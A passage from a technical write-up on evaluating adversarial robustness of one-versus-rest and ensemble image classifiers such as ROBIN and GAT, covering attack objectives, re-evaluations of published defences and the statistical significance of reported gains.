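| Both | 3,259 | 1,950 |

The joint softmax attack thus fooled the model on about 19% more images than best arm's separate attacks did, with a tenth of the attempts. Softmax succeeded on 382 images where best arm failed, and failed on only four where best arm succeeded.

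### Logits or probabilities

The softmax attack may have been weaker than it could have been. Qian and colleagues describe it as a softmax layer over the "predictions" of the binary classifiers, but don't make clear whether these are logits or the probabilities from a sigmoid. The combined model gives the same label either way, since a sigmoid doesn't change which score is highest. Both versions are differentiable, but their gradients are very different.

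Take an image on which the true class has a logit of 6, the rival −2 and each of the eight other classes −6. With a softmax over the logits, the cross-entropy gradient multiplies the true component's gradient by 1 − p_y and every other component's gradient by its own p_k. With a softmax over the sigmoid outputs, each of these weights also contains the slope of the sigmoid, σ(s)(1 − σ(s)). That slope is 0.105 at the rival's logit and only 0.0025 at the true one. The following table gives the weights relative to the true component's:

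| Attack objective | True class | Rival | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over logits | 1 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Softmax over sigmoid outputs | 1 | 5.2 | 0.11 |
| Margin loss | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The softmax over sigmoid outputs nominally attacks both components, but it acts mostly on the rival's. With unit gradients and a cosine of 0.2, a step with weights of 1 and 5.2 moves the margin by about 1.35 per unit of budget, compared with 1.55 for the margin loss and 1.2 for an attack on one component. The imbalance grows as the attack progresses. If the rival's logit rises to 0 while the true one stays at 6, the weight on the rival's gradient goes from 5 to 17 times the weight on the true component's. When the true logit is about 20, rounding reduces the true component's gradient to zero.

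If the published attack used probabilities, it gave less weight to the true component on images where that component was more confident. That could explain part of the small difference between softmax and best arm, since best arm includes an attack on the true component alone.

Removing the last layer can change a model's predictions. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) reports that an ensemble of four adversarially trained multiclass networks kept 49.7% accuracy under the strongest attack. Removing the softmax lowered this to 48.7%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 87.6% to 86.4%. Averaging logits gives a different classifier from averaging probabilities, so the lower robust accuracy may be due to a slightly worse model rather than a better attack. An evaluator can still use the version without the softmax to search for perturbations, provided they test those perturbations on the original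 ensemble. One-versus-rest models avoid this problem because removing all the sigmoids doesn't change any labels.

### When one component dominates the gradient

Even when an attack uses logits, one term of the margin can dominate the gradient and mislead the attack. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example with two logits and a one-dimensional input at x = 0, which the attacker can move by up to 2 in either direction. Near the start, the true logit falls steeply to the right, while the wrong logit rises gently to the left. The margin's gradient follows the steeper term, so PGD moves to x = 2, where the model still classifies the input correctly. An attack that only raised the wrong logit would have moved left to x = −2 and succeeded.

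The same problem occurred in real networks. On a CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training, attacks on a single term of the margin were weaker than attacks on the whole margin, as expected. On four other published defences, an attack that only raised the highest wrong logit was stronger than the attack on the whole margin. In one case, the attack could succeed by *increasing* the true logit, because the wrong logit then rose even faster.

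To measure the imbalance, Ma and colleagues look at the pixel values on which the two terms pull in opposite directions. They add up the absolute gradient of the margin where the wrong logit's term is larger (r₁) and where the true logit's term is larger (r₂), and compute

$$\mathrm{GIR} = \max\left\{\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right\}$$

A value near 1 means neither term dominates. The ratio can reveal a problem, but it doesn't predict how much an attack overestimates robustness.

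A combined model seems especially exposed to this problem. ROBIN's components train separately, so nothing keeps their gradients at a similar size. If two components' gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.2, and their entries behave like correlated normal variables, they would typically have opposite signs for about 44% of the pixel values. Under an l-infinity budget, PGD uses only the sign of the total gradient, so the component with the larger gradient determines the direction for most of these values.

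The remedy is to run the attack in two stages. In the first stage, half of the restarts raise only the highest wrong logit and the other half lower only the true one. In the second stage, every run switches to the full margin. Six of 17 defences were susceptible to the problem, and on these the two-stage attack lowered robust accuracy by over two percentage points more than the best earlier single attack. ROBIN's best arm attack resembles the first stage, since it attacks one component and then stops. Continuing each of its runs with the full margin would improve the attack with little extra compute.

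Ma and colleagues identify label smoothing as a major cause of imbalanced gradients. The diversity term in Song and colleagues' coded ensemble turned out to be label smoothing, and the ensemble's accuracy under PGD depended heavily on it.

*TREND* (2020) proposes a related attack on ensembles of complete networks. In its example, the average gradient was almost identical to one member's gradient. Averaging the directions of the members' gradients instead, so that each member counts equally, produced the most successful attack of those compared.

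Scaling the components' gradients to equal length helps against a one-versus-rest model when a sigmoid has shrunk one of them. But if one component's logit really does respond three times as strongly to perturbations, the attacker should exploit the difference. For example, if the two gradients have lengths 1 and 3 and are at right angles, following the margin's own gradient moves the margin by √10 ≈ 3.16 per unit of budget, while weighting the two directions equally moves it by only 4/√2 ≈ 2.83. It is therefore best to start with the plain gradient of the logit margin and use equalised directions for some of the restarts.

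### A targeted attack, step by step

None of ROBIN's six attacks runs a joint attack towards each wrong class in turn. Top 2 comes closest, but it considers only the second-highest class. A procedure that covers all of them looks like this for ten classes:

1. Wrap the ten components in one function that takes an image and returns ten logits. If a component has separate outputs for yes and no and the defence ranks classes by the probability of yes, use the yes output minus the no output. Check that the highest logit reproduces the defence's labels on clean images.
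2. For each wrong class t, run PGD on the targeted margin loss s_t − s_y, starting from a random point within the budget.
3. Repeat with more random starts. Begin some of the runs with only s_t or only −s_y, then switch to the full margin.
4. Increase the number of steps and restarts, and try several step sizes, until robust accuracy stops falling.
5. Count an image as misclassified if any run found a successful perturbation at any step, even if a later step undid it.
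6. Test every successful image on the original defence, with its own decision rule, and check that the image is within the budget and has valid pixel values.

The targeted loss is consistent because if s_t is higher than s_y, the true class no longer has the highest score and the predicted label is wrong, whatever the other eight components output. If any adversarial example exists for an image, at least one of the nine targeted losses has a positive maximum. Andriushchenko and Hein use the same nine comparisons to certify their trees.

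An untargeted margin loss also uses the whole model, but at each step it steers the attack towards whichever wrong class is closest. The attack can therefore spend the entire run on a class it can't reach, as in the toy example by Gowal and colleagues. Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of one of their attacks on models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases, by more than eleven points in three of them. Part of this advantage may come from additional runs, because the targeted version targeted nine classes while the untargeted one had five random restarts. On MNIST the untargeted version usually did better, which is a reason to include both.

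In a targeted attack on a one-versus-rest model, the loss s_t − s_y depends on only two components, so each step needs gradients through two networks. Running one attack for each of the nine wrong classes therefore takes 18 network gradients per step, only 1.8 times the ten needed for a single untargeted softmax attack through all components. The other eight components are needed only at the end of a failed run, to check whether a third class has overtaken the true one by accident.

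More attack steps can also change the comparison with the single network. On ResNet-50 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, going from ten PGD steps to twenty lowered ROBIN's accuracy from 46.1% to 44.7% and the multiclass network's from 44.4% to 43.9%, so ROBIN's lead shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8. Qian and colleagues report no l-infinity results beyond twenty steps, and the lead might have shrunk further with more steps.

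The only test of a margin-type objective was the Carlini-Wagner attack, which left ROBIN with 63.8% accuracy on the l-infinity ResNet-18, 19 points more than ten-step PGD did. This attack has to balance causing a misclassification against keeping the perturbation small. A margin objective shouldn't be so much weaker than cross-entropy on the same model, so the balance or the optimiser settings were probably poor. The result doesn't indicate how well a targeted margin attack with a fixed perturbation budget would work.

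### Pairwise scores and votes

The same procedure works for a pairwise model once each class has a single logit. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, give the construction for linear classifiers. Let s_ij be the score of the component for classes i and j, positive if it favours i, with s_ji = −s_ij. The logit of class i is the sum over its contests:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \ne i} s_{ij}$$

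If the components are linear, this sum is also a linear function of the image, so the pairwise model is equivalent to a one-versus-rest model with K linear scores. With neural networks, the sum is generally nonlinear, but it is still a differentiable function with K outputs, which is enough to run PGD.

In a ten-class model, the margin between dog and cat depends on the 17 of the 45 components that compare a dog or a cat with something. The cat-dog component counts twice, because lowering its score takes support from one class and gives it to the other. The other 28 components don't affect the margin, so a targeted attack can ignore them. Similarly, in a code matrix, only the columns where the two classes' rows differ affect the margin.

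These logits match the defence exactly only if the defence adds up raw scores. If it adds up probabilities, as Gupta and Amin's model does, the summed logits may rank the classes differently. The summed probabilities are then the correct objective, but their gradients vanish where the components are confident. Summing logits instead gives useful gradients everywhere, although it can lead the attack towards images that the real model still classifies correctly. The evaluator can therefore attack both sums and test every perturbation on the real model.

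Hard votes need a smooth replacement for the vote count. One option is

$$V_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(s_{ij} / T)$$

where σ is the sigmoid and T sets how gradual the change from one vote to the other is. The attack towards class t then maximises V_t − V_y. With a small T, the sum is close to the real vote count, but only components near a tie have a noticeable gradient. Consider a component with a score of 0.5 and another with a score of 8. With T = 1, the first has about 700 times as much weight as the second. With T = 4, it has 2.4 times as much. A small T suits an attack that needs to flip one or two undecided components, and a large T is better if the attacker has to move confident ones, so it makes sense to try several values.

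Tramèr and colleagues describe a general technique for such cases, called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attack runs the unchanged defence, with real votes, in the forward pass and uses the smooth version only to compute gradients. The label used at each step is therefore the one the defence would actually output, with ties broken by the defence's own rule.

When the components vote, the attacker also has to avoid wasting effort on those that are already wrong. A component that votes for dog by a wide margin counts no more than one that does so narrowly. An attack designed for summed logits would still increase the margin, because a wider margin adds to the sum. Perdomo and Singer point out this weakness in attacks on averaged ensembles and use losses that become zero once a classifier is fooled.

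They tested this on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images that all five classified correctly and an l-2 budget of 0.8. Attacking the average of the networks' logits reduced their mean accuracy to 26.2%, while a single perturbation computed from the sum of the zeroing losses reduced it to 16.2%. The second attack ran for 40 steps and the first for roughly five, so the choice of loss may account for only part of the difference. They aimed to fool as many networks as possible, which is close to what an attacker needs against a model that takes a vote. Against a model that adds up scores, the attacker only needs to change the total, and one very wrong component can outweigh several correct ones.

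### AutoAttack on the combined logits

Once the combined model returns K logits, an evaluator can also run AutoAttack on it. Its four attacks work in different ways:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and adds some of the previous movement to each step. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far. It runs once for 100 steps.
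- **Auto-PGD with a targeted loss** uses the same step-size rule but runs towards nine wrong classes, with 100 steps for each.
- **FAB** (fast adaptive boundary attack) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It approximates the boundary between the true class and one target class by a flat surface, and also tries nine targets with 100 steps each.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and observes the scores, up to 5,000 times.

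An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model whose activation function hides gradients by design. Its accuracy was 40.0% under the first attack, 32.3% under the second, 79.3% under FAB and 20.4% under Square Attack. FAB failed completely, and Square Attack, which does not use gradients, was the strongest. Together, the four attacks reduced accuracy to 18.5%, so the others succeeded on some images where Square Attack failed. In a combined model, a similar result would suggest that some layer or decision rule is blocking the components' gradients.

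The targeted runs of Auto-PGD use a version of the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. In its untargeted form, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the familiar margin. Dividing by the spread of the logits makes the loss independent of their scale, so a defence can't weaken the attack by multiplying all its logits by a large number. With the logits from the earlier example (6, −2 and eight times −6), the loss is −8/12 ≈ −0.67, and it stays the same if all ten logits are a thousand times larger.

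A single binary component has no third logit, so this loss is undefined for it. If the second-largest logit replaced the third in the denominator, the numerator and denominator would be equal except for their sign, so the loss would always be −1 or 1, with a gradient of zero. No other loss that ignores shift and scale can solve this, because any two different logits can be shifted and rescaled to 0 and 1, so the loss can depend only on which of the two is larger. The targeted version, which replaces z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits, needs at least four classes.

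An evaluator can attack one component alone by using Auto-PGD to raise or lower its score. But the combined model is the one that matters, and with ten classes its logits meet both requirements. It is important to pass AutoAttack these logits rather than the sigmoid outputs, because otherwise the first attack applies a softmax to probabilities, as described above, and the DLR loss has the same problem with the slopes of the sigmoids. The DLR loss's scale invariance doesn't correct this, because it only cancels a factor that all the logits share. Vote counts are also unsuitable, since three of the four attacks need gradients and the fourth relies on a score that doesn't change until a vote flips.

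On an image that resists every attack, AutoAttack's four attacks evaluate the combined model at least 6,900 times. For a ten-class one-versus-rest model, this takes at least 69,000 forward passes through the components, plus the backward passes. Running the targeted margin attack first saves time, because AutoAttack then only has to run on the images on which it fails.

For well-tested single networks, running more standard attacks after AutoAttack lowers robust accuracy only slightly. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) combined 17 attacks against the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences and lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.99 percentage points compared with AutoAttack. When the architecture is unusual, attacks adapted to its design can lower robust accuracy much further. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"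 Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used such attacks on a classifier that combines predictions from several layers and image resolutions. It had withstood multiple state-of-the-art attacks, but the adapted attacks reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

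## What stronger attacks did to published results

An outside group has attacked a defence built much like ROBIN. *GAT* (Yin, Kolouri and Rohde, 2019) trains one binary classifier per class with PGD and, in one version, returns the class with the highest score. Tramèr and colleagues, who call the method asymmetrical adversarial training, at first expected it to withstand their attacks because the design was simple and the original tests looked careful. They lowered its robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, below what ordinary adversarial training achieves with a single network.

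### Clean positives and perturbed negatives

The asymmetry is in the training data. Component k learns to separate *clean* images of class k from *perturbed* images of all other classes. If its score is h_k, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y=k}\big[\log(1+e^{-h_k(x)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\ne k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\log(1+e^{h_k(x+\delta)})\Big]$$

The cat component thus learns to score clean cats high, and to score dogs and trucks low under any perturbation within the budget. Unlike ROBIN's cat component, it never trains on perturbed cats.

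Yin and colleagues chose this objective to detect adversarial examples. If a classifier makes no mistakes on clean images and labels an image "cat", the image is either an unaltered picture of a cat or an altered picture of something else, and the cat component only has to tell these two apart. Strictly, the negatives should include only perturbations that make the classifier output "cat", but they drop this condition because it complicates the inner maximisation. The attacker then has more options, so the maximum cannot fall, and training minimises an upper bound on the intended loss.

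They use the trained components in two ways. In the *integrated classifier*, a separate ten-class network chooses the label, and the component for that label then accepts or rejects the image. The *generative classifier* has no separate network. It returns the class with the highest score and rejects the image if that score is below a threshold τ. The name comes from treating each component as a model of how likely an image is within its class:

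$$p(x \mid k) = \frac{e^{h_k(x)}}{Z_k}$$

The class with the highest score is then the most probable if the classes are equally common and all the constants Z_k are equal. Nobody can compute these constants for a deep network, so their equality is an assumption. ROBIN's comparison of raw scores from separately trained networks relies on a similar assumption.

Robust accuracy changes meaning when a model can reject images, because an attack then succeeds only if the model accepts the image and gives it a wrong label. A model that rejected everything would have a robust accuracy of 100%, so a result means little without a limit on how many clean images the model may reject. Tramèr and colleagues report results at a false-positive rate of 5%, presumably meaning that the model rejects 5% of clean images. Yin and colleagues use "positive" for clean images, so the same setting in their paper would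 be a true-positive rate of 95%.

This setting makes the threshold very loose. In one CIFAR-10 test, Yin and colleagues give the threshold as a score of −5, which corresponds to a 0.7% probability that the image is a clean member of the class. The model therefore accepts many images that the winning component classifies as adversarial.

### An objective that leaves out the true class

To fool the generative classifier on an image of class y, the attacker needs a wrong class t that outranks the true class and also clears the threshold:

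$$h_t(x') > h_y(x') \quad\text{and}\quad h_t(x') \ge \tau$$

Yin and colleagues' attack maximises the highest wrong score, max h_i(x′) over all i ≠ y. A high wrong score helps to clear the threshold, but it doesn't have to outrank the true class. Suppose the attacker controls one number δ between −1 and 1, and the scores on a picture of a dog are

$$h_{dog} = 1 + 3\delta, \qquad h_{cat} = \delta$$

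with all other scores too low to matter and a threshold of −5.

| δ | Dog score | Cat score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Dog |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Dog |
| −1 | −2 | −1 | Cat, accepted |

The attack moves to δ = 1 because the cat score is highest there, but the label is still dog. The successful perturbation is at the opposite end, where both scores fall but the dog score falls further. The objective is therefore inconsistent, like that of the average-gradient attack on ROBIN.

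Yin and colleagues had found this objective more effective overall than cross-entropy and the margin loss, but the other two did better when the model accepted more than 90% of clean images. This makes sense because under a strict threshold, the attacker's main difficulty is pushing a wrong score high enough, and their objective does that. Under a loose threshold, almost any score is high enough, so the attacker needs the wrong class to outrank the true one. The 5% setting is in the range where they found the other losses more effective.

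The attack on the integrated classifier has a related fault. It first fools the ten-class network, then raises the highest score among the components for incorrect classes. Suppose the network now predicts "cat", the cat component's score is −7 and the deer component's is −4. The attack raises the deer score, but the model uses only the cat score, so it still rejects the image.

### Nine targeted attacks

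Tramèr and colleagues attacked the generative classifier once for each wrong class t. PGD first maximises the target's lead over all other classes,

$$L_t(x') = h_t(x') - \max_{i \ne t} h_i(x')$$

until the lead reaches a small positive constant. It then maximises h_t alone, so that the model doesn't reject the image. If the lead shrinks too far, the attack goes back to L_t. In the dog example with cat as the target, L_t equals −1 − 2δ, so PGD moves to δ = −1 and succeeds.

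For the integrated classifier, the attack's first stage uses the ten-class network's logits, and the attack then raises the component for class t. Tramèr and colleagues considered a simpler version that raises the component for whatever class the network currently predicts. They rejected it because the prediction can switch during the attack, for example from cat to deer, which wastes the part of the budget already used on the cat component.

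Each target gets 100 PGD steps. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Model | Original attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Generative classifier | 55% | 37% |
| Integrated classifier | 30% | 11% |

The better objective probably explains only part of the 18-point drop for the generative classifier. The new attack also takes up to 900 steps per image, whereas Yin and colleagues used 20 for their classification results on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues don't separate the effects of the objective, the number of targets and the number of steps.

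The integrated classifier does worse because the component for the true class plays no part in it once the ten-class network has made a mistake. That network had ordinary training, so an attacker can fool it with very little of the budget. The rest of the budget is available for fooling one component, and the attacker can choose which. If each of the nine wrong components can be fooled on 10% of images, independently of the others, at least one can be fooled on

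$$1 - 0.9^9 \approx 61\%$$

of images. Yin and colleagues argue that optimising the components one by one is equivalent to optimising the whole detector, because the components' errors are independent. This is true for a fixed set of test images, since each image goes to one component. It's no longer true when an attacker can choose the component.

Testing the components one at a time couldn't reveal either problem. Yin and colleagues measured the probability that a random clean image of a class scores higher than a random perturbed image from the other classes. For the airplane component, this was 0.922 against 20 PGD steps and 0.920 against 500, so more steps barely helped the attacker. The cat component was the weakest, at 0.79. All of these tests used clean images for the positive class, as in training, so they didn't measure how far an attacker could lower the true class's score.

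### Why it did worse than ordinary adversarial training

In Yin and colleagues' tests, a ten-class network that Mądry's group had adversarially trained kept 46.9% accuracy, and the generative classifier kept 55%, eight points more. The stronger attack reduced the generative classifier's accuracy to seven points below the roughly 44% that Mądry's public model keeps under the strongest attacks. Even this comparison favours the generative classifier, because it can reject images while the ten-class network has to label every one.

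Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the training is responsible, because it teaches the wrong components to keep their scores low on altered images but doesn't teach the true component to keep its score high. Suppose a clean dog picture has a dog score of 3 and a cat score of −8. Training has limited the attacker's influence on the cat component, so the cat score can rise only to −4. The dog component hasn't been trained to keep its score high on altered dog pictures, so its score can fall to −6. If one perturbation does both, the label becomes cat, with a score above the threshold of −5.

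If the dog component had also trained on perturbed dogs, its score might fall only to −1, and the label would still be dog. A stricter threshold of τ = 0 would also stop this attack, because the attacker would have to raise a wrong score to 0, which the components are trained to resist. But it would also make the model reject more clean images. The training objective therefore suits a strict detector better than a classifier that has to accept 95% of clean images.

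Tramèr and colleagues propose perturbing each training image for every component, including the one for its own class, but they didn't train such a model. ROBIN already trains this way, so it doesn't have this weakness.

### How close 37% is to the true value

Further attacks could still lower the 37%, but Tramèr and colleagues doubt they would lower it much. The generative classifier only takes the maximum of ten ordinary networks' scores, and nothing in this design should mask gradients. When Yin and colleagues allowed large perturbations that raised one component's score, recognisable features of that class appeared in the image, as researchers had seen with other robust models. The attack is also simple, which leaves less room for coding errors. Using 200 steps and ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

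The last of these reasons is the most direct, but it is stronger evidence about the optimiser than about the objective. Results from the original tests of single components were just as stable when Yin and colleagues added steps and restarts, yet those tests still did not reveal the weakness. A better reason to trust the new result is that the nine targeted losses together cover every wrong label, although 37% remains an upper estimate.

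Yin and colleagues responded only briefly to the re-evaluation. In the abstract of the conference version of *GAT*, they promised a "performance guarantee to norm constrained adversaries". In the abstract of the October 2022 revision, they claimed only that the detection method can withstand such attacks, and in a footnote they refer readers to Tramèr and colleagues for "a thorough evaluation". The CIFAR-10 results in the main text still come from the original attacks. They also chose the CIFAR-10 models by test-set performance, and say they therefore make no claim about how well the method generalises.

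### Weak attacks during training

Adversarial training protects a model mainly against the perturbations that the training attack finds. If that attack is too weak, the model can be less robust than one trained with ordinary adversarial training. The generative classifier's training attack missed every perturbation that lowers the true class's score. Even an attack on the right images can be too weak if its settings are poor.

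Yin and colleagues found such a case when they trained two airplane components with a small budget of 2/255. Both used ten PGD steps, but of different sizes. The table gives the probability that a clean airplane scores higher than a perturbed image of something else:

| Step size in training | Attack with 10 steps of 0.5/255 | Attack with 40 steps of 0.1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
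| 1/255 | 0.997 | 0.885 |

The component trained with larger steps looks better in the first test and much worse in the second. During training, it learned to separate the perturbed training images from the clean airplanes perfectly in under a hundred iterations, while its performance on clean test images got worse. It may have learned to recognise traces of the perturbation instead of the airplane. Asymmetric training makes this shortcut possible because all positive images are clean and all negative images are perturbed. Smaller steps in the test attack probably leave different traces, which the component doesn't recognise.

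Tramèr and colleagues found a related problem in ME-Net, a defence that randomly deletes pixels, reconstructs the image and passes it to a single network. The version with adversarial training had 50% accuracy at 8/255 under the original attack, which followed the gradient for one random deletion at a time. Averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions at every step lowered accuracy to 32%. The same ResNet-18 keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding the defence made the network less robust. They think the attack used in training was too weak, since it didn't average over the randomness either.

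### A coded ensemble with unusable gradients

Verma and Swami's coded ensemble, published in 2019, used no adversarial training. A sigmoid maps each component's score to a number between 0 and 1, and the ensemble predicts the class whose row in the code matrix is nearest to these outputs. Verma and Swami argued that the components learn different tasks, so a single perturbation would rarely fool enough of them to cause a misclassification. They reported 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack with an l-infinity budget of 0.031, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network against twenty PGD steps.

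Verma and Swami also reported that the ensemble still had almost 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so this budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The ensemble then has to give all of them the same label, which is right for only 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Its true robust accuracy at this budget is therefore at most 10%, and the attack must have missed adversarial examples for almost 30% of the images. Verma and Swami had instead taken the falling accuracy at larger budgets as evidence that the ensemble did not mask gradients.

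The code suggested a cause. After the sigmoids, the implementation took a logarithm and applied a softmax, and the cross-entropy used by the attack added another logarithm. In exact arithmetic, much of this chain cancels. For positive class scores u,

$$\frac{e^{\log u_j}}{\sum_i e^{\log u_i}} = \frac{u_j}{\sum_i u_i}$$

Rounding in the intermediate steps can still make the gradient useless. When a sigmoid's output rounds to 1, its computed slope is zero, and a later step that takes log(1 − output) returns minus infinity. The gradient with respect to the image may then be zero, extremely large or undefined, even though a small change to the image would change the component's logit.

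Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the logarithm from the model they used to compute gradients, and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss (which they call a hinge loss). They then ran a separate attack towards each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts for each. An attack counted as successful if any of its 100 steps produced an adversarial example.

| Attack at a budget of 0.031 | Accuracy |
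|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 57% |
| Margin loss without the sigmoids and logarithm | Under 20% |
| With nine targets, five starts and success at any step | Under 5% |

Repairing the gradients and changing the loss thus together account for at least 37 points of the drop. The wider search lowered accuracy by far fewer points, but it removed most of the accuracy that remained.

An attack needs both repairs together, as Philippon and Gagné found with other ensembles. They attacked an ensemble that sums the probabilities of 16 ordinary ten-class networks. PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy to 0.4%. When they removed each network's softmax but kept cross-entropy, the measured accuracy rose to 61.3%. When they also switched to the margin loss, it fell to zero. Cross-entropy probably failed because the sum of the 16 networks' logits is very large, so rounding erases the gradient.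 An evaluator who removed the softmax but kept cross-entropy could have concluded that this ensemble was robust.

### An ensemble of specialists

An earlier attack targeted networks that divide up the classes but are not binary classifiers. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether several weak defences can form a strong one. Among other defences, they tested "specialists+1", an ensemble of networks that each specialise in a subset of the classes, plus one general network. Its designers intended it to detect adversarial examples and had tested it with attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

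He et al. designed an attack for the ensemble that looked for the smallest l-2 change that defeated it. They drew 100 test images from each dataset and attacked those that the model classified correctly. The attack defeated the ensemble with small changes. It also defeated two other combined defences. One of these consisted of three unrelated detectors, and fooling all three together took hardly more distortion than fooling the strongest one alone.

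This comparison with the strongest component is useful because a combined defence can beat an undefended network just by containing one good component. He et al. also found that adversarial examples made for one defence often worked against others, which may be why combining defences added so little. Their small sample is enough to show that a defence usually fails, but not to measure a difference of a few percentage points between two robust models.

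### Faults that leave signs and faults that don't

Tramèr and colleagues also re-evaluated an ensemble of multiclass networks trained to give diverse predictions. The original evaluation used a PGD attack with ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so the attack could reach the limit only by moving in the same direction at every step. The reported accuracy was 48% at a budget of just 0.01. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%, and using 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeated runs and an attack that starts from a heavily altered image reduced it to zero.

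| Model | Adversarial training | Before | After | Main fault in the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, generative | On negatives only | 55% | 37% | Ignored the true class's score |
| Yin and colleagues, integrated | On negatives only, not in the ten-class network | 30% | 11% | Could raise the wrong component |
| ME-Net | Yes | 50% | 32% | Didn't average over the randomness |
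| Verma and Swami | No | 57% | Under 5% | Unusable gradients |
| Diversity ensemble | No | 48% | 0% | Steps too few and too small |

The budgets differ, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. Still, the models with some adversarial training kept part of their accuracy, and the two without it kept almost none. This suggests that most of the surviving robustness came from adversarial training, not from combining networks. But ME-Net kept 15% without adversarial training, and Philippon and Gagné's coded ensemble also kept some accuracy without it.

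A poor objective doesn't always lead to an overestimate of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues attacked EMPIR, a majority vote of three networks, by following the gradient of the networks' average probability. They knew this objective didn't match the vote, because an attacker needs to fool only two of the three networks. The attack still lowered accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. When a model has many adversarial examples, even an attack with the wrong objective can find them. The objective matters more for a model that is partly robust, such as Yin and colleagues' generative classifier or possibly ROBIN.

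A poor objective is also harder to notice than masked gradients. Verma and Swami's results contained an impossible number, which anyone who knew about the grey image could have spotted without running the model. The same check would have found nothing wrong with the generative classifier, because Yin and colleagues' objective fooled the CIFAR-10 model on 99.95% of test images when they removed the limit on the perturbation. Without that limit, the attack could change an image of a dog until the cat component scored it higher than the dog component did. The objective failed only at small budgets, where the attacker often has to lower the true class's score as well. Finding that fault required comparing the attack's loss with the rule the model uses to choose a label.

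## Judging whether a measured gain is real

Qian and colleagues compared ROBIN with a single multiclass network of the same architecture, trained with the same budget and hyperparameters. The table gives their results against 20-step PGD. The perturbation budgets are 8/255 (l-infinity) and 0.5 (l-2) on CIFAR-10, and 25/255 and 2.0 on MNIST.

| Model | Norm | Clean: single / ROBIN | Under PGD: single / ROBIN | Gain |
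|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 63.3% / 58.5% | 30.3% / 33.6% | 3.3 |
| Small CNN, CIFAR-10 | l-2 | 74.3% / 75.8% | 47.4% / 55.4% | 8.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 76.6% / 80.5% | 43.2% / 44.4% | 1.2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | l-2 | 89.0% / 86.9% | 61.5% / 63.5% | 2.0 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 80.7% / 84.7% | 43.9% / 44.7% | 0.8 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | l-2 | 90.6% / 88.3% | 61.2% / 63.4% | 2.2 |
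| Small CNN, MNIST | l-infinity | 99.2% / 99.1% | 95.7% / 95.9% | 0.2 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | l-2 | 98.1% / 97.5% | 71.2% / 73.1% | 1.9 |

With TRADES as the training loss, ROBIN's ResNet-18 had higher robust accuracy than the single network against ten-step PGD, by 2.0 points under l-infinity and 1.9 under l-2. Its clean accuracy was lower by 4.0 and 1.1 points, respectively. With MART, the gains in robust accuracy were 0.5 and 0.3 points.

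ROBIN is ahead in all twelve comparisons, which would rarely happen by chance. But ROBIN would also be ahead every time if the attack worked slightly less well on it than on a single network. The consistent lead is therefore evidence against random error but not against this kind of bias.

### Sampling error and training runs

If a model classifies a share p of n test images correctly under attack, the standard error of that share is

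$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 44% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. If the two models' results were independent, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of 0.7 points. A gain of 1.2 points would then be 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of about two.

Both models face the same images, however, and they probably fail on many of the same ones. Let b be the number of images that only ROBIN gets right, and c the number that only the single network gets right. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

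$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

A gain of 1.2 points means that b − c is 120. If the models disagree on 1,500 images, the standard error is 0.39 points and the gain is three times that. If they disagree on 3,000, the gain is only 2.2 times the standard error. Qian and colleagues don't report b and c, although anyone with both models' outputs could easily count them.

Training the same architecture again from a different random start also changes its robust accuracy. Qian and colleagues give no spread between runs, but their appendix contains a clue. Two tables compare the single ResNet-18 with ROBIN, one with balanced sampling and one without. Balancing doesn't affect the single network, since CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, and most of its results are the same in both tables. For the l-2 model trained with a budget of 1.0 they differ:

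| Single ResNet-18, trained at l-2 budget 1.0 | Clean | Budget 1.0 | Budget 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the table without balancing | 87.7% | 62.9% | 31.5% |
| In the table with balancing | 89.0% | 61.7% | 28.1% |

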